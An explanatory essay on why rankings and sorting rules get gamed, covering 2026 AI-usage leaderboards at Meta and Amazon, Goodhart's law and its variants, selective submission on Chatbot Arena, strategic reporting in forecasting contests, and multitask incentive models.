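# Why Rankings and Sorting Rules Are Gamed, and Which Gaps Can Be Closed

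## What a ranking rule rewards, and what counts as gaming it

A ranking orders people, organisations or products by a score. A sorting rule puts them into categories, such as pass and fail. Schools, hospitals, search engines and employers use both to allocate money, attention and jobs, usually because what matters is hard to observe and a number is available. Anyone subject to such a rule has a reason to raise the number, but raising it is not always the same as doing what the designer wanted. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have written about this difference since the 1970s, and computer scientists later did too.

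An unusually clear example comes from the first half of 2026, when employees at several large technology companies competed on internal leaderboards to use the most AI. Usage was measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Running up one's count became known as "tokenmaxxing".

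### The AI-usage leaderboards of 2026

An employee at Meta, Facebook's parent company, built a dashboard named "Claudeonomics" after Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that it tracked how many tokens more than 85,000 employees used, displayed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees kept AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by calling a model repeatedly) running for hours to raise their counts. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, described the work at the top of the board as throwaway, which anyone who opened the prompts could see.

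Claudeonomics went offline in April, two days after the press reported on it. A notice on the dashboard cited the leak of its data. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked by the company, and neither explanation mentions waste.

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard named after the company's coding assistant, Kiro. It awarded badges to heavy users. The Financial Times reported that staff gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) identified the in-house tool they used as MeshClaw. Several employees admitted to the technology news site 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained about that employee's low use of AI. Workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and the same employee called maximising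 the throughput "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*). The internal announcement said the goal of spreading AI use had been achieved, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cost and cheating. They were at least partly right. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which recounts a Financial Times story, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but had cost Amazon money because people inflated their consumption. Amazon switched to "normalised deployments", a measure meant to capture how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

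By June the trend had reversed. The Information (2026) reported that Meta had told staff in a memo it would limit their token use, and *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) listed AT&T, Uber and Walmart among the companies doing the same. But 404 Media found a leaderboard at Salesforce, also with badges, after Amazon's had closed.

### Target, score, rule, gap

The *target* is the quality or behaviour that a rule's designer wants to find or encourage. For KiroRank, this was roughly the use of AI to speed up software work. The *score* is the observable number or evidence that stands in for the target, which for KiroRank was tokens. The *rule* is the procedure that turns scores into ranks, categories and rewards.

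People respond to the rules they infer, even if those rules are not public or official. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reported that Amazon told employees token counts would play no part in performance reviews, yet several of them worried that managers were watching the counts anyway. One employee had reason to worry, having been told in a review to use AI more.

The *gap* is the difference between what the rule rewards and what the designer wanted. *Gaming* means raising one's rank or category without a matching rise in the target, and *improvement* means raising it by raising the target itself. The two can look identical on a leaderboard, such as one that ranks engineers by the tokens they use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive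 for it. If this estimate, by one executive about one engineer, is right, the engineer's high token count is improvement. A colleague who reached the same count by having an agent rewrite the same file all night would be gaming.

The *manipulation cost* also matters. This is what a participant must spend to raise the score by one unit without improving. On the token boards it was close to nothing for employees, because they supplied a prompt and their employer paid the bill.

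Gaming and rule-breaking are different, and either can happen without the other. An employee who set an agent to a pointless task gamed the board without breaking a rule, because the employee did use the tokens and the board counted them correctly. Forging the usage log would have been both gaming and rule-breaking. An engineer who uses a forbidden tool to finish useful work sooner breaks a rule without gaming anything. One reason to keep the terms separate is that people often use "cheating" even for conduct that no rule forbade.

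The definition also doesn't require bad faith. Someone who believes that running every e-mail through a chatbot improves it may climb the leaderboard without producing anything more. This counts as gaming because of its effect, though nobody would want to blame the person for it. Honest effort can also fail in the opposite way, by raising the target without changing the score.

Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on the target, so a designer who hasn't decided between two targets can't say which behaviour is gaming. Designers are often vague about their targets. If Amazon only wanted its staff to become familiar with AI agents, an employee who spent a week automating useless prompts had arguably done what the company hoped for, but if it wanted better software sooner, the week was wasted. The official announcement leaned towards familiarity as the target when it declared the goal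 achieved, but Treadwell's complaint about cost makes little sense unless the target was better software sooner.

### Position and category

Under a ranking, the reward depends on position, so no fixed number of tokens guarantees it. The number needed depends on how many everyone else uses. Suppose a board displays the top two of four engineers, whose useful work consumes 40, 30, 20 and 10 million tokens a month. The engineer at 20 can take second place by burning a little over 10 million idle tokens. The engineer at 30 can then burn some to get the place back, and the two can keep overtaking each other. After a few rounds, the order may be the same as at the start, with a much larger bill.

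If a sorting rule replaces the board and labels anyone above 25 million a "heavy user", the engineer at 20 million adds just over 5 million and stops. The two already above 25 million have no reason to add more, and the one at 10 million may decide that adding another 15 million is not worth the trouble. The *cut-off* is the score at which the category, and with it the reward, changes abruptly. Under a sorting rule, people just below the cut-off have the strongest incentive to raise their scores.

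The bank JPMorgan Chase sorts its engineers into light and heavy users of AI, and the label may influence performance reviews, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). Amazon's target that 80 percent of its developers should use AI every week, which heise online also reports, divides developers into those who used AI that week and those who did not. A developer who enters a single prompt therefore raises the percentage as much as one who makes real use of AI on all five days. Rules that combine ranking and sorting are common. Claudeonomics ranked people but displayed only 250 of them, which put the cut-off at a position instead of a fixed score.

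### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Kerr

Four short formulations come up whenever people discuss such cases, often as if they were interchangeable.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A correlation that held before anyone used it for control may not hold afterwards.

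Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote in 1976 that the more people base decisions on a quantitative social indicator, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it damages the processes it was meant to track. When teaching narrows to the test, for example, scores become a worse measure of learning and the teaching itself gets worse.

The sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997, in a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version extends the point from monetary control to any evaluation of people, at the price of sounding like a law without exceptions. (Strathern's "target" is the number that people aim at, which is the score in the vocabulary above.)

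In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr puts the fault in the reward. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research may measure research well and still reward the wrong thing.

KiroRank fits Kerr at least as well as Goodhart, because the token count remained an accurate count of tokens but lost its value as evidence about anything else.

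### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"The measure goes bad" covers several different events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them. In their model a regulator cares about a goal G, cannot observe it, and acts on a proxy M instead, for example by accepting only cases where M is at least some threshold c. (G is the target and M the score.)

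*Regressional* failure requires only noise. If the score M is the target G plus error, a very high M probably reflects both a high G and a lucky error. When G and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected amount by which G exceeds its average is the amount by which M exceeds its own average, multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). If the variances are equal, a case that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points above average on the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to overcome because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount the score. The discount corrects the estimate, but it doesn't change the ranking if the error variance is the same for everyone.

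Selecting on M still helps in this simple case, because a higher threshold raises the average G, but this depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normal. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so a designer who picks the highest scores is selecting for error.

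*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes cases outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low above their design tolerance, so the link between measured wind and damage changes where the damage is worst. Similarly, anything managers at Meta knew about the link between tokens and productivity came from people who had used fewer than 281 billion tokens.

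*Causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. A teacher who changes the grades in the register sets M directly without improving G, so the grades no longer carry information about learning. This counts as causal failure only when the teacher is the one relying on the grades; if someone else is using them to judge the teacher, it belongs to the remaining variant.

In *adversarial* failure, another agent with goals of its own breaks the relation. The standard example is the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the model, the agent's goal after the incentive equals its goal before the incentive plus M, and neither term contains G. An Amazon developer who wanted interesting work and a secure job, and then also wanted a badge, fits this model.

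The list is a good guide to how one designer's proxy fails, but it covers competition between participants much less. In the model, the regulator chooses a fixed threshold c. On a board that displays 250 names, c is the score of the person in 250th place, and it moves whenever anyone near it uses more tokens. A participant can also gain by lowering somebody else's score or by agreeing with rivals that nobody will try too hard, and a relation between one M and one G captures neither move. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that further dynamics remain to be explored.

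A sequel, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), adds failures that arise among several agents, such as feeding false inputs to another agent's system. In one model, a metric is reliable up to a level *a* and misleading beyond it. Each agent can raise the metric by less than *a*, but together they raise it by more. If *a* is 100 and thirty agents each contribute 5, the total is 150, though no agent's contribution would have been harmful alone. The examples mostly involve two parties or individually harmless agents, and Manheim explicitly leaves out coordinated manipulation. The paper still does not cover ranking, where one participant's gain is another's loss.

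### Where a gap can sit

Knowing where the gap is helps someone repair a rule more than knowing which law the gap illustrates. Gaps can occur in five places, and the token boards had them in nearly all five.

The score may partly reflect chance. Two equally good engineers can end up far apart on the leaderboard because one was assigned a month of migrating a huge codebase and the other a month of small fixes, even though neither tried to game it.

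Some of the work may not affect the score. For example, talking a colleague out of building a useless feature uses no tokens. People with limited hours will notice which activities raise their score.

It may be possible to change which people, tools and weeks a count includes, or where one category ends and the next begins. A developer who sends one prompt a week does just enough to count toward Amazon's 80 percent target.

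A participant's reward may depend on how rivals rank, as it does on any leaderboard with a limited number of visible places. In that case, the easiest way to move up may have nothing to do with the participant's own work.

Finally, the participants may supply the inputs that the rule uses to compute the score. On KiroRank they generated the tokens that the board counted, and on other rankings they cast the votes, place the links or write the citations. Improving the calculation does not help much, because even a flawless calculation would use inputs chosen by people with a stake in the result.

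## Chance in the score: many attempts and risky bets

Chance creates the gap between score and target that is easiest to calculate. This gap exists even when nobody tries to exploit it, but a company allowed to enter many times can keep its luckiest result, and a contestant who gains only from finishing first has a reason to gamble.

### How much of a high score is luck

A score can be modeled as S = Q + E, where Q is quality (the target), E is an error unrelated to quality, and both are normally distributed. This is the setting of Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional failure. On average, quality accounts for the same share of a high score's distance above the mean as it does of the total variance. If Q and E have equal variances, someone who sees only the score has no reason to attribute more of that distance to quality than to error, so a score 2 points above the mean implies, on average,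 quality 1 point above the mean and 1 point of luck.

If everyone enters once under the same conditions, luck makes the ranking less accurate but doesn't favour anyone in advance. This is no longer true when entrants can choose how many attempts to make.

Suppose a company submits N products of identical quality and publishes only the highest score. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Because the products are equal, the published score is the highest only by luck. The chance that all N errors stay below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. With ten entries, this chance is one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, so the median highest error is 1.5 standard deviations. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54, and rises to about 2 with 27 entries.

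The first few extra entries add the most to the expected lead, which is 0.56 standard deviations with two entries and 0.85 with three. Going from 27 entries to 100 adds only about 0.5.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators, formerly LMArena and now Arena, turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model of strength θ₁ beats one of strength θ₂ with probability θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂). On the published scale, a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57 percent of the votes between them.

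*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several variants of a model under code names, saw the scores privately and published only the variant they preferred. To count the variants, the researchers collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed ten variants to Google and 27 to Meta, all 27 tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Including Arena's separate board for images, Meta's total was 43. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin. The version published at the NeurIPS conference no longer names Meta in its abstract, but adds that the provider with 27 variants released one that took second place.

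Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the board. They disclose this and explain that the study began because Cohere suspected Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that publishing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which the simulation described in the text doesn't support.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's maker could pick from several variants while the rival submitted one.

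The operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on a variance the researchers had picked. The objection is correct, since the expected maximum is a multiple of the standard deviation. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides disagree less about luck than they seem to. A single vote between equal models carries little information, and Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 27 identical variants should then score about 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14. The paper's formula, σ√(2 ln N), gives 18 for 50 variants, which is too high because the formula is an approximation for very large N.

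Most of a 50-point gain therefore has to come from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues also consider variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the noise raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to 21, which puts the best of 50 about 47 points above the family's average. Quality accounts for 91 percent of the variance, and so for about 43 of those 47 points, with luck adding the other 4. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead bias and point out that it never disappears, however many votes come in. But with unlimited votes, the model selected would be one that voters really do prefer, so picking it is an improvement if the goal is to please Arena's voters. The remaining objection is that the ranking compares one company's best of 27 attempts with its rival's only attempt.

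Cohere also tried the strategy on the real board. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right. If these are 95 percent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should end up about 12 points apart on average. But Singh and colleagues are also right that this noise was enough to put four other models between the two copies. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so chance is a less likely explanation.

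LMArena's best argument is that luck matters less once a model is public and new people vote on it. If a score combines 3,000 votes from the selected test with 3,000 new ones, the expected boost from luck falls by half, and after 27,000 new votes only a tenth is left. This requires the model to keep appearing in contests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can also distort the scores of those that remain. In a simulation with four models and a gradually changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

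### More entries also bring more data

Each private variant also collects prompts from Arena's visitors, which its maker can study or train on. Cohere raised its share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by going from one variant to three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received less than 30 percent. One reason is that Arena showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with 3.3 percent for the startup Reka's most frequently shown model. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

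Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent came back word for word in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures containing 0, 30 or 70 percent Arena data. Another AI model then judged the resulting models' answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent without Arena data to 42.7 percent with the 30 percent mixture and 49.9 percent with the 70 percent mixture. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve. It was 66.5 percent without Arena data, 64.4 percent with the 30 percent mixture and 65.9 percent with the 70 percent mixture.

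LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result is not evidence about scores on the live board. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which is Goodhart's original point. The experiment therefore makes a gain on the live board plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

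### The testing policy now

The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, that its rules had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. Its earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did let providers test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear. The later rules do explicitly allow them, and under those rules LMArena also gave providers up to 20 percent of the votes along with the result.

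Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. They also asked Arena to sample models more evenly, to treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and to publish a complete list of retired models.

Arena has adopted only part of this. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still lets providers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test ends. If a provider releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. In 2025, LMArena planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.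 Arena now also publishes a list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had noted that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Another clause now requires a provider that launches a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* online in late October 2026 keeps all these rules. Arena does forbid retraction for models that are already public; once their test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

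Arena defends private tests by saying that AI companies try many variations before a release anyway, and that its platform gives the public a say in which ones move forward. This is a fair reason to allow the tests, but not to hide how many there were. The fresh votes correct for luck, but without the number of tests, readers can't tell whether a model in second place was its maker's first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

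### Why a first prize rewards risk

A participant allowed only one entry can still exploit chance by making that entry riskier. This is clearest in forecasting contests, because they often use a scoring rule that, on its own, rewards honest forecasts.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get the highest expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast y the score 1 − (y − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is θ, reporting y instead lowers the expected score by (y − θ)². A forecaster who is paid the score should therefore report honestly.

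Now suppose that only the highest score wins a prize. One hundred forecasters know that an event has probability 0.7, and all of them report 0.7. The organiser breaks the tie at random, so each has a 1 percent chance of winning. If one forecaster reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster is closest to the outcome whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning from 1 percent to 70 percent. Their expected score falls only from 0.79 to 0.7899.

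The others can make the same calculation, and somebody will report 0.72. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, worked out where this ends when all forecasters share the same information. With enough contestants, every report is 0 or 1 in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This holds both for equilibria in which each forecaster picks a fixed report and for those in which all randomise in the same way. In the example, 70 forecasters would report 1 and 30 would report 0, and each would again win 1 percent of the time. Somebody who switched from 1 to 0 would win 0.97 percent of the time, and somebody who went back to the honest 0.7 would never win. The organiser then can't tell from first place who forecasts well, but could still learn the right probability by averaging the hundred reports, which gives 0.7.

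Honest forecasters can lose this way even to people who aren't strategic. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with probability 0.5, for which Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win unless she exaggerates, even though she is by far the best forecaster of the three.

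Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, to predict games in the American college basketball tournament. In an interview quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), Landgraf described modelling both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. This broke no rule, but the organiser received forecasts designed to win instead of Landgraf's best estimates.

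### More events do not always restore honesty

Even in a very long forecasting contest, roughly honest reports from everyone need not be an equilibrium. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the folklore that luck averages out over many events, so that honesty pays in the long run. In the example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the rest know nothing and report 0.5 throughout. The expert does better by hedging, for example by reporting values halfway between the truth and 0.5, than by being honest.

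Suppose an expert correctly expects each of 32 events to happen with probability 0.9, while the crowd reports 0.5. Under quadratic scoring, the expert beats the crowd by reporting 0.9 if more than 70 percent of the events happen, or by reporting 0.7 if more than 60 percent happen. Hedging to 0.7 therefore cuts the expert's chance of losing from about 8 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 100,000. The benefit is tiny, but the expert gives up nothing for it in a contest that pays only for winning. The organiser, however, receives forecasts that are all 0.2 too low.

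A contestant who is behind has reason to exaggerate, which makes their score more variable, and one who is far ahead has reason to hedge, which makes it less variable. Football teams do the same when they play long balls while losing and slow the game down while winning. Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants will be roughly honest. Both must think they can win, and both must be unsure enough about the outcomes and each other's forecasts. Very long contests tend to violate the first condition, because the gap between the scores grows until the weaker forecaster has no realistic chance of winning.

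### A lottery that makes honesty the best strategy

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic forecasting contest can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative for every belief a forecaster might hold. A contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some change to a report must leave the winner unchanged. They propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which accuracy determines each forecaster's odds.

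With n forecasters and one event, everybody starts with a chance of 1/n. Once the outcome is known, the organiser gives each forecast a proper score between 0 and 1, subtracts the average score of the other forecasters, divides the difference by n, and adds the result to the starting chance:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The adjustments cancel out across forecasters, so the chances sum to 1, and none can fall below zero. The organiser then draws the winner at random using these chances. Forecasters cannot influence each other's scores, so they can improve their odds only by raising their own expected score, which means reporting their true belief. In the earlier example, changing the forecast from 0.7 to 0.71 now lowers the chance of winning from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent.

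The subtraction is essential because dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also produce valid chances, but would distort the forecasts. That sum can depend on the outcome, so forecasters would shift their reports towards the less likely outcome.

The drawback is that accuracy improves a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly. The formula limits that chance to 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2 percent of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event, award a point to its winner, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. As the number of events grows, small advantages add up, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

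This version needs the stronger assumptions that the events are independent and that forecasters believe information about one event is irrelevant to the others. Someone predicting an election state by state doesn't fit if they expect the polls to be wrong in the same direction everywhere. For such cases the organiser can average each forecaster's chances over all events and hold a single lottery, which keeps everyone honest but brings back the 2/n limit. Both versions also assume that forecasters care only about winning and that the number of contestants is fixed. But the single lottery gives every entry a starting chance of 1/n, so anyone who can register twice nearly doubles their chance of winning. A lottery that discourages risky bets can therefore still be gamed by entering many times.

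### Fewer events, or no lottery

The point lottery needs many events. Under the original guarantee, picking a nearly optimal forecaster out of 100 could take on the order of a million events. The Kaggle contest that Landgraf won had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. In their 2021 paper, Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events needed for n forecasters grows like n log n, not n² log n as the earlier proof had suggested, and that this lottery cannot improve on that rate. If one perfect forecaster faces 99 hopeless ones, the perfect one has a 2 percent chance of winning each point and each of the others has slightly under 1 percent, so it takes many events before none of the 99 is ahead by luck.

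They therefore stopped requiring exactly honest reports and instead used "follow the regularized leader", a machine learning method that makes the chances of winning change smoothly with the total scores. A tiny change in a report can no longer turn a certain loser into a certain winner, and any report too far from the forecaster's belief is always worse for the forecaster than some other report. The number of events needed grows only like log n, the same rate as if everyone were honest.

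Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used either method, and suspect that organisers dislike picking winners at random. Their own method involves no lottery, and they see the problem as noise in the outcomes. If an event with probability 0.05 happens, a forecaster who said 0.06 scores very badly, even though the forecast was nearly right. WOMAC instead compares each forecast with an estimate built from the other contestants' forecasts, giving more weight to contestants who have been accurate on other events. In the example, this estimate might be 0.04, so the forecast of 0.06 would score well.

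Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the organiser could score forecasts against the true probabilities, then under a broad range of conditions a contestant with honest rivals could do no better than to be honest too. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which is about making honesty strictly best whatever the others do. On data from real forecasting contests, WOMAC predicted performance on new questions better than the usual method did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that WOMAC keeps contestants honest when it uses an estimate in place of the true probabilities. The estimate also comes from the contestants, so a group of them might be able to influence it.

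### Removing the gain

Chance is unusual among the gaps because a designer can calculate its size without knowing anything private about the participants. On Arena, publishing all the entries would remove the advantage of picking the luckiest. The best of 27 equal variants has an expected lead of two standard errors. Averaging the 27 scores removes that expected lead and reduces the error to about a fifth of a single score's. Collecting more votes also helps, but slowly, because halving the error due to chance takes four times as many.

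In forecasting, the simplest remedy is to drop the first prize and pay everyone according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers rarely do so because one large prize attracts attention and it is cheaper to pay one winner than hundreds of contestants. Netflix, for example, attracted attention by offering a million dollars for a better way to predict film ratings. Organisers who keep the prize can still get honest forecasts if they choose the winner by lottery.

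## Effort moved to what is measured

Even a score unaffected by luck usually covers only part of a job, which gives people a reason to neglect the rest. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They started from an American debate about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would be better. In the model, teachers can shift their effort in this way, and a fixed salary can then be the better choice.

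### A measured task and an unmeasured one

Suppose a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on reasoning. A test measures t₁ with some error, and nothing measures t₂. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. Effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), but the teacher would do some of both even without a bonus, for example out of concern for the pupils.

If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

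α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on reasoning. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task makes further work on the other harder for the teacher, and C₂₂ is the rate at which further work on reasoning gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on reasoning that the teacher drops for each unit she adds to basic skills. The best bonus is therefore the employer's gain on the measured task minus its loss on the unmeasured one.

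Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10, an hour on reasoning is worth 30, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from reasoning. The best bonus is then 10 − 15 = −5, so the employer would like to pay for lower scores. But a teacher can lower scores without any effort, so a negative bonus is useless and the best choice is no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

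If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁. A negative C₁₂ is plausible where the main difficulty is getting teachers into the classroom, because a teacher who comes in to prepare students for the test can also teach what isn't tested.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, in which any bonus for speed, however small, makes a builder neglect everything else. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The builder likes working up to a point and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, but the job is worthless if no attention is paid to detail. Suppose the builder will happily work ten hours, and the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. For a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each, which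 gives a value of 25. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder spends no time on care, so even if the total rises to 14 hours, the value is 0 × 14 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often reward it, because the buyers can specify and check quality. The collapse to zero happens only if the builder doesn't care how the hours are divided. A builder who takes pride in careful work would give up some of it for a bonus, but probably not all of it for a tiny one.

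### How well the score lines up with the target

One can judge a measure by how closely the actions that raise the score match those that raise the target, as well as by which tasks it covers. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two numbers, one for this mismatch, which he calls distortion, and one for risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version without risk.

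Let a₁ be good teaching and a₂ be drilling pupils on likely exam questions, and suppose that

learning = 3a₁ + a₂

score = a₁ + 3a₂

The teacher's cost of effort is ½a₁² + ½a₂². With a bonus of b per point, the teacher chooses a₁ = b for good teaching and a₂ = 3b for drilling, so drilling gets three times as much effort. The table shows what happens as the bonus grows.

| Bonus per point | Score | Learning | Cost of effort | Learning minus cost |
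|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

Raising the bonus above 0.6 still raises the score, but the extra effort costs more than the extra learning is worth. The employer bears that cost, because it has to offer a salary that makes the job worth taking. If it could see effort directly, it would ask for a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, which gives learning of 10 at a cost of 5.

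Baker's distortion is the angle between the two lists of coefficients, (3, 1) for learning and (1, 3) for the score. The cosine of this angle is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. It would be 1 if the same mix of actions raised both, and 0 if paying for the score did nothing for learning. The best bonus is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the lists' lengths, which is 1 here, so the bonus is 0.6. It produces 0.6², or 36 percent, of the best possible net gain of 5.

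Learning never falls in the table because Gibbons chose a cost function in which the two tasks don't compete for the teacher's attention. If the teacher's hours are fixed, each unit of effort moved from good teaching to drilling adds 2 to the score and takes 2 away from learning. A stronger reward can therefore do harm either by increasing learning too little to justify the extra effort or by reducing it.

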